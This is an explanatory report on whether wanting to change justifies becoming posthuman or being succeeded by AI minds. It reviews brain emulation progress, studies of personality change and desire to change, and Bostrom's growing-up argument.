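# Wanting to Change, Continuing as Oneself, and Being Succeeded by AI Minds

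## The questions and the cases

A person of sixty may well be glad to have changed since they were ten. Few adults would trade their knowledge, tastes or loves for a child's, although the child might have been sorry to lose some of theirs. Writers on the future of technology have compared this with a much stranger prospect, in which human beings turn into minds very unlike their present ones or are replaced by such minds. Some infer that humans should welcome that prospect, as adults welcome having grown up.

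This report considers three kinds of mind. A posthuman has at least one capacity (health span, cognition or emotion) far beyond what present humans can reach, and people now alive might become posthuman through drugs, surgery or machinery. An upload is a working computer copy of a particular person's brain, which engineers would make by scanning it. The third kind is an artificial intelligence that was never human. Any of these may be a successor mind, meaning a later mind that takes the place of an earlier person or of humankind, whether or not it is the same person or the same kind of being. AI successionism is the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to take humanity's place.

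On its face, the sixty-year-old's gladness shows only that one large change was welcome to the person who came out of it. Drawing a conclusion about AI from this requires assuming that the same holds before the change, and that it still holds when the one who comes out may not be the one who went in. Applying it to humankind is harder still, because a species has no single point of view from which to be glad of anything. These assumptions might all be true, but each needs its own defence.

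### Three questions

Someone who wants to speak Mandarin wants to speak it themselves, and would not be satisfied if a neighbour learned it instead. But a researcher who wants a disease cured may not mind who cures it. So it matters what people want when they want to change, and whether an heir could satisfy that want on their behalf. Surveys and psychological studies can help answer these questions.

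They cannot settle when a later mind continues an earlier person in a way that matters for that person's welfare, or how well their life goes for them. People have a special concern for their own future good, which philosophers call prudential concern. It is why people dread their own toothache tomorrow more than a stranger's. The puzzle is which later minds a person should have this concern for. Derek Parfit, whose account of survival shaped much of the later debate, doubted that the answer depends on whether the later mind is the same person.

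The remaining question is how much people's wishes about being replaced should count in judging a future of AI successors. They might count heavily, only so far as they match people's idealised preferences (what someone would want if fully informed and reflecting well), or hardly at all compared with the successors' welfare.

Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. A woman may want to become an upload and wrongly believe that she would survive the procedure. One can still ask whether the future would be better if many people got the same wish.

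### Seven cases

People can easily switch from one kind of successor to another in the middle of an argument without noticing. Seven cases cover the range, ordered roughly by how closely the later mind is tied to one earlier person.

1. Ordinary ageing. A child of ten turns into an adult of sixty, with a body that grew out of the child's and some of the same memories. It happens to everyone who lives long enough.

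2. Enhancement of a living person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015) defines enhancement as the use of biomedical means to improve human form or functioning beyond what health requires. Cosmetic surgery, blood doping and drugs for memory or mood are standard examples, and all exist. The purpose decides whether an operation counts: surgery to strengthen a cyclist's ankle is treatment after an injury and enhancement if the aim is to win races. Such interventions work on single traits, often at some cost to others, and none has yet produced a posthuman.

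3. Gradual replacement. Surgeons swap a person's brain, part by part, for artificial parts that do the same work, until no living tissue remains. The patient might stay awake and talking throughout, which gives the case much of its interest. Cochlear implants already stand in for damaged parts of the inner ear, but nobody has come near to replacing a brain.

4. Scan-and-copy upload. Walker (2011), in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, imagines a customer who steps into a scanner at a kiosk. The machine records the molecular building blocks of the brain and destroys the brain as it goes. A robot with a new computer brain then wakes and says "It's me. I made it." Either the customer has moved into the robot, or the customer is dead and the robot has the customer's memories. Nobody can do this in 2026.

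5. An AI built from one person's records. Engineers train a model on someone's diaries, messages or recordings until it writes or talks much as that person did. Crude versions exist, and companies sell chatbots of this kind to the bereaved.

6. An AI trained on human culture at large. Today's large language models are the obvious example. They learn from the writing of a great many people and are copies of none of them.

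7. An AI with no such inheritance. It would learn by its own trial and error, or from data that has nothing to do with people. Only narrow examples exist. AlphaZero, a program from the company DeepMind, learned chess and Go from the rules alone by playing against itself (and even then, people had invented the games).

Ageing, enhancement and gradual replacement are ways for one person to change. An upload copies one person's mind. The AIs of cases 6 and 7 matter here mainly as possible replacements for humankind, though they could just as well live alongside it. Uploads could also replace humankind if everyone uploaded.

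Case 5 is the awkward one because it can look like case 4 from outside. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) separate the two by distinguishing simulation from emulation. A simulation matches a system's outputs, given the same inputs and starting conditions, but does not necessarily reproduce what goes on inside. An emulation matches the outputs by running the same internal causal processes, at some chosen level of biological detail. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on one person's diary. A diary holds far too little information to determine the state of its author's brain, so the model can pick up the author's style and opinions and still lack nearly everything else. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, the model will most likely invent a plausible one, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory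 or report that there was none.

That distinction concerns causal structure. It leaves open whether even a perfect emulation would be conscious, or would be the person it emulates, and Zanichelli and colleagues set both questions aside.

### Where brain emulation stands

Zanichelli and colleagues found that, by 2025, comprehensive emulation of mouse and human brains had not got beyond proof of concept, and the largest piece of human brain mapped down to its synapses measured about one cubic millimetre. Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues (2026) write in *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* that scanning more tissue would not be enough, because neuroscientists cannot yet turn even very detailed images into models that reliably reproduce the activity they measure.

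The fruit fly gives an idea of how far there is to go. In September 2026 a collaboration published what Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls the largest brain map to date, covering the brain and nerve cord of a male fly. Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2026), in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, count 166,691 neurons in it. Such a map, called a connectome, records which neurons connect to which and through how many synapses. It omits the exact strength of each synapse, the delay across it and the electrical properties of each neuron, as the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026). Modellers have to measure, fit or guess the rest. In a simple model of the fly brain that Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024, every neuron has the same settings, and a single constant, found by trial and error, scales all the connections.

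Simple models can still produce striking videos. In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems showed a virtual fly that walked, groomed itself and looked for food. The brain model driving it came from the 2024 work, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. Eon's chief executive announced "We've uploaded a fruit fly", a claim that *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* quotes and disputes. The company's own technical post, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), was more modest and described the fly as "very much a work-in-progress". Carboncopies Foundation, which works for brain emulation and has no obvious motive to belittle a success, also rejects the claim outright in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*. Six months later, with the larger map out and hobbyists posting videos of flies playing computer games, Mineault still held that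 nobody had uploaded a fly.

The phrase "digital twin" can cause similar confusion. In November 2026, Stanford University announced a project to build a digital twin of the human brain. The team intends to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of imaging from roughly 100 people, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). The result would model human brains in general, so it would not be any particular person's twin.

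The experts whose forecasts appear in *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) did not expect emulations soon. They thought emulations would probably arrive, if ever, in the distant future or after artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of the intellectual work humans do), though AI might speed up the research. Machine learning systems already exist. If that ordering is right, people will have to decide what they think about the AI successors of case 6 long before anyone can upload.

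### Being the same and being alike

Numerical identity is the relation of being one and the same individual, and it differs from likeness. Two newly printed copies of a novel may be exactly alike, but they are still two books, and burning one doesn't harm the other. A copy that has stood in the sun for fifty years and filled up with a reader's notes is the same book that left the shop, though it no longer looks much like it.

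Ageing is like the example of the book in the sun. On the ordinary view, the woman of sixty is numerically the same individual as the girl of ten, however little they have in common. An upload may be the reverse, since the robot at the kiosk could be far more like the customer than the customer is like their own childhood self, and yet be somebody else. Any number of individuals can also be alike. If engineers loaded one scan into a thousand robots, the robots would all be alike at the start, but they would be a thousand individuals.

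Walker draws a closely related contrast between token identity (the same particular thing) and type identity (the same pattern). He imagines a choice between two manuscripts of a lost Shakespeare play, one in Shakespeare's own hand but missing the last two pages, and the other a complete copy by an assistant. Someone who cares most about the play will take the copy. Walker thinks uploading loses the token but saves the type, and that the trade may be worth making. The dispute is over whether people are like plays in this respect.

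Opinion is split on whether a full emulation of a person would be genuine revival. In *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025) asked 22 people who work on preserving human bodies for possible revival. Sixteen at least leaned towards yes, and five leaned against or rejected the idea. The sample is small and its members have a stake in revival, so the result is weak evidence of what other people think. McKenzie and colleagues also cite a survey of philosophers about a teletransporter that destroys a traveller's body and builds an exact replica elsewhere. In that survey, 40.1 per cent considered the process death and 35.2 per cent considered it survival.

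The upload's own testimony could not settle the matter either. One of the practitioners observed that a faithful emulation of an enthusiast would remain enthusiastic, while a faithful emulation of a doubter would be unhappy to learn what it was running on. So when the robot says "It's me", the family learns only that the copy is a good one, because it would say the same thing whether or not the customer had died.

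### What makes a life go well

Any claim that a change is good or bad for someone relies on a view of what makes a life go well, and philosophers commonly sort such views into three families. Experience theories hold that only how life feels from the inside counts. On this view, a man whose colleagues despise him behind his back has lost nothing if he never finds out or suffers for it. Desire-satisfaction theories hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want, whether or not they ever learn of it. On this view, a woman who emigrates and wants the orchard she planted to survive is better off if it does, even if she never hears about it. Objective-goods theories hold that some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for a person whether or not they want or enjoy them. John Rawls described a man whose one pleasure is counting blades of grass. An objective-goods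 theorist will think that this man's life lacks something, even if he is perfectly content.

The choice of theory affects whether replacement harms someone. Suppose a person wants humankind to last and dies content, and AI takes humanity's place a century later. On experience theories, this does not harm that person. On desire theories it may, but only if the theory counts desires that are frustrated after death, which some versions do not. On objective list theories, the answer depends on what is on the list, for instance whether it includes having one's work carried on by other people.

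A theory of welfare leaves open how to compare futures that contain different individuals. On the person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway. On the impersonal view, welfare counts equally whoever has it and whether or not they exist yet. Suppose the people now alive fare equally well in two futures. In one, human descendants follow them. In the other, nobody has children, and the same number of AIs follow, with better lives. The impersonal view favours the future with the AIs. The person-affecting view finds neither future worse, because the descendants and the AIs would each exist in only one of the two. But if the people now alive want to have descendants, a desire theory implies that they fare worse in the childless future, and the person-affecting view then counts this against that future.

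## How much people change and how much change they want

Several of these arguments depend on what people want. Psychologists have gathered a good deal of evidence about the wish to have a somewhat different personality. They usually describe personality with five broad traits, known as the Big Five: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, openness to experience and emotional stability (the opposite of neuroticism). People rate themselves on a list of short statements, and researchers use the ratings to score each trait. They can then compare a person's present scores with later ones, or with the scores the person expects or would like to have.

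### Measured change

In a large American survey called Midlife in the United States (MIDUS), 3,808 adults took the same Big Five personality test in 1995–96 and again in 2004–06. In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) calculated the agreement between the two sets of scores as 0.52, where 1 would mean that nobody's scores had changed.

So about ten years of ordinary adult life bring a noticeable change in personality, or at least in how people describe it. The figure probably overstates the change, because people who fill in a short questionnaire twice do not give identical answers even when nothing about them has changed. Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky (2017), in *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change*, tested two other questionnaires over two weeks and found correlations of about 0.80 and 0.92 between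 people's first and second answers. The MIDUS test may be more or less consistent than those, but every such test has some noise, which looks like change when answers from two dates are compared.

*Personality intervention affects emotional stability and extraversion similarly* cites pooled analyses which found that personality keeps developing throughout adulthood, though more in younger adults. Some changes are for the worse. W. W. Norton's textbook chapter *Personality Change* describes a German study in which people who lost their jobs became less agreeable, less conscientious and less open to experience over four years, but returned to their earlier levels if they found other work. Late in life, conscientiousness, extraversion, openness and agreeableness typically decline. Comparing a posthuman future to growing up therefore relies on a period of life when personality tends to change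 for the better.

### Forecasting one's own change

Quoidbach and colleagues tested whether people foresee such changes. They recruited 7,519 adults aged 18 to 68 through the website of a popular television show (80 per cent were women) and had them rate their current personality. They then randomly assigned each person to retake the test either as they would have answered ten years earlier or as they thought they would answer ten years later. They compared the forecasts of 18-year-olds with the memories of 28-year-olds, those of 19-year-olds with those of 29-year-olds, and so on, so that both groups were describing the same ten years of life.

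At every age, the people looking forward described less change than the people looking back. The same gap appeared when 2,717 people rated the importance of ten values, such as security and success, and when 7,130 people answered questions about their best friend and their favourite music, food, holidays and hobbies. For values and favourites, the gap narrowed with age but did not close. Quoidbach and colleagues call this the end of history illusion, because people of all ages seem to think they have only just become the person they will remain. The studies, including some smaller ones, covered more than 19,000 people in total.

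A 28-year-old may report more change than an 18-year-old forecasts because either the forecast or the memory is inaccurate. Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, criticized the researchers for relying on memory instead of following people over time. The researchers had tried to check the memories against the MIDUS data, however. In their own sample, the agreement between current and remembered personality was 0.51, almost the same as the 0.52 MIDUS found between personality measured at the start and end of a decade. The agreement between current and forecast personality was higher, at 0.65. If these figures are comparable, people remembered about the right amount of change and forecast too little.

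But the two projects used different personality tests, as Jarrett pointed out. The MIDUS results may also contain more noise, because participants took their tests about ten years apart, whereas the television viewers described both selves in one sitting, in the same mood and with the same reading of the questions. If some of the apparent change in MIDUS was noise, the viewers remembered more change than people really undergo, and the forecasts were more accurate than they seem.

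Jarrett also passed on a subtler objection: people may expect to change without knowing in which direction. Suppose a woman thinks her extraversion is as likely to rise by one point as to fall by one point. Her best single forecast is that it will stay the same, although she is certain it will change. Quoidbach and colleagues had anticipated a similar objection. They asked another 1,163 people how much they had changed as a person over the last ten years and how much they would change over the next ten, and reported change was again greater than predicted change. The objection largely doesn't apply to this result because the question was about the amount of change, but the answers still depend just as much on memory.

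The questions about favourites were an attempt to avoid errors of memory, since most people can presumably recall who their best friend was. But these questions can make a group appear to have the illusion even if everyone in it judges the odds correctly. Someone who rightly thinks that each of five favourites has a 40 per cent chance of changing should answer "the same" to all five, because that is the more likely answer each time, yet on average two of the five will change.

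In the last of the studies, 170 people said how much they would pay for a concert. Those who named their current favourite band would pay $129 on average to see it in ten years' time, while those who named their favourite band of ten years ago would pay $80 to see it in the coming week. Quoidbach and colleagues concluded that people overpay for a future chance to indulge a present taste. But Jarrett noted that the second group knew things the first could not. They might have seen the band many times since, or disliked its later albums, so the $49 difference may not all be a mistake.

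### Following the same people

The obvious remedy is to record people's forecasts and check them later. Harris and Busseri did this in 2019 for life satisfaction, using three waves of MIDUS roughly nine years apart. Participants rated their satisfaction from 0 to 10 and said how satisfied they expected to be in ten years. *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'* (Busseri and Harris, 2020) restates the result that 38 per cent forecast the right amount of change, 36 per cent too little and 26 per cent too much. The illusion therefore applied to a large minority. Among the younger adults, 56 per cent ended up less satisfied than they had expected. Older people tended to err the other way, and 40 per cent ended up more satisfied than they had forecast.

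Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020), in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, analysed the same survey and came to the opposite conclusion. They argued that averages hide change. If one person's satisfaction rises by three points and another's falls by three, the average stays the same although both people have changed. When they measured the size of each person's change, ignoring direction, they found that people on average forecast too little change, especially between their early forties and early seventies. Busseri and Harris replied that they had looked at individuals too, and that direction matters. Someone who expects to be two points more satisfied and ends up two points less satisfied has forecast the size of the change correctly, but their forecast is still off by four points.

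The two camps disagree more about what to measure than about the numbers. When Busseri and Harris repeated the analysis of how much people changed, regardless of direction, they also found that people had forecast too little change, an average of 0.82 points on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with an actual 0.97. Ordinary noise in a single question, answered years apart, could account for much of that 0.15-point gap. When they took direction into account, people had expected about a quarter of a point more improvement than they got. We can't infer much about personality from either result, since a person can become more satisfied with life without becoming a different sort of person.

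Molouki and colleagues came closer to a direct test. They gave personality and values questionnaires to 155 American college students twice, a year apart, and to 203 graduating students twice, four months apart. The graduating students also took a ten-question factual quiz each time, as one measure that did not rely on self-description. In the first session, all the students predicted their later answers, and in the second they tried to recall their earlier ones.

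On average, the students forecast less change than they later remembered, as in the 2013 studies, but the difference was small (about 0.18 standard deviations). Their answers had actually changed more than they forecast (by 0.72 standard deviations) and more than they remembered (by 0.51). Part of these gaps must again be noise, because the researchers compared each forecast and each memory with an answer given in the same sitting. Even so, memory seems to be a poor measure of how much people have changed.

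The noise cannot so easily explain the direction of the errors. After a year, about half the students in the first group scored lower on desirable traits and about half scored higher, so the average hardly moved. People in a separate sample had regarded an increase in any of the five traits as an improvement. The 78 students whose scores fell had forecast a rise of nearly 4 points on a 100-point scale, but they dropped by about 12. The 77 whose scores rose had forecast a gain of nearly 8 points and gained 13. Few students had expected to get worse, and those few expected only a slight decline.

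Molouki and colleagues conclude that people see themselves as unfinished and expect to keep improving, but leave out the ways they might decline. The results varied considerably between measures, and the students were in their early twenties, when optimism about one's character may be highest. If older people share this habit, it may limit how far anyone can trust their own enthusiasm for a large change. Someone looking forward to an enhancement may picture the gains and leave out the losses, as these students did when imagining an ordinary year.

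### How many people want to change

The figure that researchers quote most on wanting to change comes from the psychologists Hudson and Roberts. In 2014 they reported that between 87 and 97 per cent of their American participants, most of them undergraduates, wanted to change, depending on the trait. Their questionnaire, part of which W. W. Norton reprints, includes items such as "I want to be talkative". People answer on a scale from "much less than I currently am" to "much more than I currently am", with no wish to change in the middle. The average answer on the extraversion items is about 0.8, where 1 stands for "more than I currently am" and 2 for "much more". So even the 97 per cent can include many people who want only a little more of a trait they already have.

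In *Who in the World Is Trying to Change Their Personality Traits*, Baranski, Gardiner and colleagues (2021) asked 13,278 college students in 55 countries and Hong Kong whether they were currently trying to change an aspect of their personality, which takes more than wishing to change it. With men and women weighted equally, 60.4 per cent said yes. The share ranged from 21.4 per cent in Kenya to 81.9 per cent in Thailand, and was 48.5 per cent in the United States. Nobody has a good explanation for this range. It may not reflect differences between whole countries, because all the participants were students, with a mean age of about 22. Age itself may matter less than one would think, though. W. W. Norton describes an internet survey of 594 people aged 18 to 74 in which age and the desire to change were almost uncorrelated.

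The students wrote down in their own words what they were trying to change, and three assistants sorted the answers. Of those who gave one, about 30 per cent wanted more emotional stability, 20 per cent more conscientiousness, 16 per cent more extraversion and 14 per cent more agreeableness. The goals were mostly homely ones. More than half of those working on their conscientiousness wanted to be more productive, and more than three-quarters of those working on their extraversion wanted to be more sociable. Hardly anyone was trying to lower a trait, or to become more honest or more humble. (There were exceptions, including people who thought themselves too trusting, or too carefree and happy.)

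The students who were trying to change were also less happy than the others and more prone to anxiety and low mood, though the correlations were modest. Unhappy people may look for something in themselves to fix, or finding fault with themselves may make people unhappy.

In her master's thesis, *Exploring Characteristics and Predictors Associated with Lack of Desire*, Ackerman (2025) looked for people who do not want to change. She asked 1,102 undergraduates at Michigan State University whether they wanted to change or had a goal of changing, either in their personality in general or in each of the Big Five traits. Their answers depended heavily on which of these questions she asked.

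| Ackerman's students | As a desire | As a goal |
|---|---|---|
| Would change "my personality" | 37.3% | 28.8% |
| Would not change "my personality" | 46.4% | 54.3% |
| Would change at least one of the five traits | 89.6% | 76.3% |
| Would not change any of the five traits | 3.9% | 12.4% |

Most of the students wanted to change at least one trait, but more students rejected than accepted the statement that they wanted to change their personality. This is partly because five trait questions gave them five chances to say yes. But even on single traits, the share who wanted to change ranged from 39 per cent for agreeableness to 57 per cent for extraversion, higher than the share for personality as a whole. The students probably took "change my personality" to mean exchanging it for another, which someone may not want even if they want many small adjustments, such as becoming more outgoing.

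Ackerman also asked students for their reasons. Those who had no desire to change could tick as many as they liked. Of these, 82 per cent said they were content with their personality despite its flaws, the same share said it made them unique, and 73 per cent said it had got them where they were. Only 12 per cent thought change would be too difficult, and 13 per cent thought it impossible. Among those who had no goal of changing, 65 per cent mentioned authenticity. So most of those who decline to change do so because they are attached to the personality they have, and they would presumably decline a technology that made change easy.

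The students who did want to change wanted more confidence (80 per cent), more self-esteem (75 per cent) and more happiness (72 per cent). Only 20 per cent gave dissatisfaction with their present traits as a reason. For many of them, then, a new trait was a means to a better life. They wanted that life for themselves, so the wish is more like wanting to speak Mandarin than like wanting a disease cured. Nobody in these surveys was asked to choose between improving and having an improved successor, so the results cannot show which people would choose. But reasons like these give little support to the idea that a successor could satisfy the wish.

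### Changing on purpose

There is fair evidence that people can deliberately change their personality, within limits. W. W. Norton describes a review of 207 studies that tracked personality through psychotherapy and found marked increases in emotional stability and extraversion over about six months on average. In another study, men between 60 and 94 who spent 30 weeks practising reasoning, crosswords and Sudoku became more open to experience. A single dose of the hallucinogen psilocybin, taken under medical supervision, raised openness for a year or more.

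*Personality intervention affects emotional stability and extraversion similarly* notes, in reviewing earlier work, that intention alone often fails to change personality. The study put younger and older adults through a socio-emotional training programme aimed at emotional stability and extraversion, the two traits people most often want to change. It reports similar effects in both age groups, which counts against the idea that older people are too set in their ways to change. It also used indirect measures of how people see themselves, because earlier research had relied mainly on questionnaires. That reliance is a real weakness, since someone who has spent ten weeks trying to become more outgoing has an obvious reason to report that they are.

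*Personality traits are less stable than people think* suggests that people may be able to change their personality deliberately because it also changes without effort. It compares personality to weight, which drifts up and down and can be influenced through diet and exercise, rather than to eye colour, which hardly varies over a lifetime and can't be altered by effort. The argument is encouraging but not conclusive, since a trait might drift for reasons that nobody can control. Still, people who think change is feasible do tend to succeed more often, so mistakenly believing that one's character is settled could help to keep it from changing.

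### What people would rather keep

*Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals* (Riis, Simmons and Goodwin, 2008) reports four studies in which young, healthy people were much more reluctant to take a drug that would enhance a trait they saw as fundamental to who they are, such as feeling at ease with others, than one that would enhance a less fundamental trait, such as the ability to concentrate. When an advertising slogan described the drug as enabling their fundamental self rather than enhancing it, people became more interested in enhancing a fundamental trait and no longer preferred to enhance less fundamental ones.

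This is surprising given the results of Baranski and colleagues. Sociability, which most would-be extraverts were working on, is close to the trait that people hesitated to improve with a drug. The two projects asked different people different questions, so their results may not conflict. But if both are right, the reluctance can hardly be a wish to keep the trait as it is. People may object to using a drug to change it. A shy person who makes herself go to parties can see the result as her own achievement, while a pill may seem to replace her awkwardness with somebody else's ease. The word "enabling" removes that worry by implying that the ease was always hers and something had been holding it back.

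The slogan changed what people were willing to take, even though it told them nothing new about what the drug would do to them. Their initial reluctance may therefore have been too shallow to count as a considered view about the self, and so may the willingness that replaced it. Survey evidence of enthusiasm for enhancement, or resistance to it, is hard to interpret without knowing how the survey described the change.

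Molouki and Bartels (2017), in *Personal change and the continuity of the self*, examined which changes seem to threaten the self. They asked 292 people to imagine changes in 40 of their own characteristics. One group imagined each characteristic improving, another imagined it worsening, and a third imagined only that it would change. For each change, people rated how much they would still be themselves, from 0 ("really be myself") to 100 ("not at all be myself"). Improvements scored 27 on average and declines 50. Changes with no stated direction scored 44, much closer to declines than to improvements.

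The kind of characteristic mattered too. In the group that heard only of change, morality scored highest at 63, followed by personality at 48, preferences at 37, experiences at 31 and memories at 26. The gap between improvement and decline was also widest for morality and personality. People could imagine becoming kinder and still being themselves, but they felt that becoming crueller would leave much less of who they were. The low score for memories may surprise readers of philosophy, since memory is central to some theories of identity.

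Improvement may feel safer because people expect it and have already made it part of their picture of themselves. In a second study, 299 people picked out characteristics they expected to improve, worsen or stay the same, and then imagined each of the three outcomes. Worsening scored 72 for a characteristic they had expected to stay the same, but only 40 for one they had expected to decline. Many of the expected declines were in memory. So people can absorb a loss into their sense of who they are if they have seen it coming.

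Whether people want a change also matters. In a third study, 310 people considered one characteristic they wanted to improve and one they wanted to keep as it was. The score was 15 when they imagined the first improving and 33 when they imagined it staying the same. People felt less like themselves when they imagined failing to change as they hoped, which gives some support to the idea that a person's self-image includes what they are trying to become.

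To test whether participants were really describing their ideal self, Molouki and Bartels asked half of a further group about the person they would ideally like to be. Staying the same scored 21 for the actual self and 37 for the ideal one, so people could tell the two apart. The pattern also did not depend on whether people started out with high or low opinions of the traits in question.

In the third study, people put 79 per cent of the moral characteristics they chose on the list of things to keep as they were, but put 71 per cent of the experiences they chose on the list of things to improve. This fits the students who were working on their nerves and study habits but not on their honesty. These people already approve of their main commitments and want to become better versions of themselves.

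Extending that finding to very large changes would be risky. Participants in these experiments imagined altering one familiar characteristic at a time, and the surveys of goals concern steps such as "more outgoing than I currently am". Nobody knows how people would rate a tenfold increase in intelligence that also altered their friendships, their sense of humour and what they found worth doing. If they saw it as an improvement, they might feel that they would survive it well. But people who were told only that they would change, and not how, reacted almost as badly as people who were told they would get worse. People may well react the same way to a transformation whose results nobody can describe in advance.

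Molouki and Bartels treat "really be myself" as a matter of degree, and they avoid the word "identity" for it. A man who says he would not be himself if he turned cruel usually means that he would have lost what he values most in himself, not that he would be dead and a stranger would have taken his place. These experiments measure that kind of loss. They don't measure numerical identity, which is whether he would still be the same individual.

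### Approving of uploads and wanting one

Uploading differs from the other changes because a faithful upload would not change a person's character. In *What Makes People Approve or Condemn Mind Upload Technology?* (2018), Michael Laakasuo and colleagues found that people who knew and enjoyed science fiction tended to approve of uploading. People who cared a lot about purity, or who were easily disgusted by sexual matters, were more inclined to condemn it. Neither tendency has much to do with whether the person would survive the procedure. Familiarity with stories in which uploading works might make it seem acceptable without giving anyone a reason to think it would work.

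Approval is a poor guide to what people would do themselves. Riis and colleagues found that people's moral view of an enhancement strongly predicted whether they wanted it to be legal but did not predict whether they were willing to take it. If uploading is similar, a survey in which most people called it acceptable would show that they did not want to forbid it, but they might still be reluctant to be uploaded themselves. Some, like the philosophers who regard teletransportation as death, might refuse because they expect to die in the scanner, and still think it acceptable for others to take the risk.

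Asking how much people would still be themselves wouldn't help much either. Because nothing about their character would have changed, someone could sensibly give the robot at Walker's kiosk a score near 0 on Molouki and Bartels's scale and still refuse to step into the machine.

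## Whether wanting to grow up is a reason to become posthuman

Most of the students in these surveys wanted to be calmer, better organised or better company. Nobody asked them whether they wanted to live to 170 with greater mental abilities than any human has had. In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2008) argues that the two wishes are more alike than they seem. He holds that becoming posthuman could be very good for people now alive, and compares it to growing up.

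### What Bostrom claims

Bostrom argues that some posthuman lives would be very good, and that it could be very good for us to become posthuman. Someone could accept the first claim and reject the second. Joseph Haydn may have had a better life than Joe Bloggs, even by Bloggs's own standards, but it doesn't follow that Bloggs would benefit from turning into Haydn, because there might be nothing left of Bloggs to enjoy that life.

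Bostrom uses "good for us" to mean that, for most people now alive, some possible posthuman life could be good to take up. He does not claim that everyone should want one. He grants that some posthuman lives would be wretched, and he leaves aside whether the change is feasible, what it would cost and how it would affect society. To refute him, a critic has to show that no version of the change could be good for most of us, not just that some posthumans would be miserable.

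The argument from growing up can be put as three premises and a conclusion:

1. Growing up was good for us.
2. What made it good, such as greater powers, better understanding and richer feeling, does not stop being good at the human limit.
3. A person could gain more of these things, beyond that limit, by steps that the person survives.
4. So becoming posthuman could be good for a present human.

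This argument is a reconstruction. Bostrom's paper compares becoming posthuman to growing up mainly to answer the worry that the person would not survive the change. His evidence that greater capacities are worth having is what people already strive for. He thinks the case for survival is strongest if the change is slow, the person freely chooses each step, and old memories, abilities and relationships mostly remain. Whether those conditions would be enough depends on what makes a later mind the same person, which is a separate dispute.

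### Growing up as the completion of a human life

Some philosophers, following Aristotle, think that each kind of living thing has a telos, a natural end towards which it develops, and that it does well by reaching that end. On this view, growing up is good for a child because it completes the normal development of a human being. Becoming posthuman would not be part of that development, so we could not infer from the goodness of growing up whether becoming posthuman would be good.

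Bostrom considers a version of the objection in which it would not be good for a clover to grow into a rhododendron, because a thriving clover is doing as well as any plant can. He replies that plants have interests only in a manner of speaking, as a squeaky wheel "needs" oil. People's interests depend partly on what they care about, or would care about under certain conditions, and someone may well care about understanding more than a human brain allows. A person's present role also doesn't settle what they should become. A farmer ought to look after her livestock only while she is a farmer, and she may have good reason to open a shop instead. Similarly, needing sleep because she is human gives a woman no reason to refuse a change that would end that need.

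Bostrom also asks what the human telos could be. If it were to spread one's genes, one of the best ways for a man to fulfill it would be to donate sperm to as many clinics as possible, but Bostrom knows of no moral philosopher who takes this to be the human good. If it is to exercise reason, as Aristotle thought, a posthuman could fulfill it at least as well as we can.

The American bioethicist Leon Kass appealed to nature more directly, calling for respect for "the special gift that is our own given nature". Bostrom's *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005) replies that nature's gifts include cancer, malaria and dementia, and that our own nature is a source of murder and racism. That is a good answer to anyone who thinks everything natural is good, but it is less effective against a critic who values particular human goods, such as raising children or friendship between equals, and fears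 that we might outgrow them.

The simple claim that growing up is good because it completes a natural development, though, fits badly with ordinary judgements. A woman who learns Mandarin at sixty isn't completing a natural development, but learning it can be as good for her as anything she learned at school. Decline in old age is as normal as growth in childhood, but nobody concludes that memory loss is good for people. Growing up seems to be good largely because of what it brings, as Bostrom's argument requires.

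The objection is right that humans do not normally develop into posthumans. Bostrom writes that if they did, we would regard a failure to do so as a misfortune, as we now do when a child fails to develop adult abilities. He is probably right, but the two cases differ as things stand. A child who never learns to speak has suffered something terrible, while an adult who cannot hear ultrasound has only missed an experience that might have been interesting. Staying human looks more like the second case. This does not undermine Bostrom's conclusion, since he claims only that the change could be good, but it makes the change seem less urgent than the comparison with a child suggests.

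Adults also have more to lose than a ten-year-old, because they may have settled commitments such as a marriage, a vocation and promises to keep. Bostrom imagines a Mr Bloggs so devoted to his wife that he would never go against her deepest wishes, one of which is that he not become posthuman. Bostrom concedes that the change might then be bad for Mr Bloggs overall, but regards this as a special case because he thinks people could keep most of their commitments after the change, and some of them better than before. That is plausible for a commitment to finish a book, but less plausible for a marriage. If a man had developed as far beyond his wife as an adult has beyond a child, he could keep every promise he had made her and still have lost what they shared.

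### Whether the gains keep their value

Bostrom supports his claim about the value of further gains by looking at the people nearest the top of the human range. He thinks they are the best judges of what a little more would be worth, and they tend to want it. He cites a study in which frail hospital patients still valued more life highly. Of the 414 patients, aged 80 to 98, 40.8 per cent would not accept any shortening of their lives in exchange for excellent health, and another 27.8 per cent would give up at most one month in twelve.

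Younger people's answers are less consistent. In an American poll, only 27 per cent said they would like to live to 100 or beyond, but 64 per cent of the same respondents thought it would be worth reaching that age even if they had to watch their diet, exercise, and avoid smoking, alcohol and stress. Adding burdens should not have made a long life more attractive. Bostrom suspects that people treated the question with burdens as a practical choice, and the plainer one as a chance to show that they had come to terms with death. Whatever the reason, such answers are weak evidence that most people want only a normal lifespan.

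His evidence about the mind is more anecdotal. He observes that musically gifted people seem at least as eager to improve as people with no ear for music, although we might expect further improvement to matter less to them. Some of that eagerness comes from money and fame, but he conjectures that gifted people would still practise harder than others if everyone were in solitary confinement for life with books and instruments. He also notes that people may have become gifted by practising, in which case their enthusiasm came first and is little evidence of what the gift is worth.

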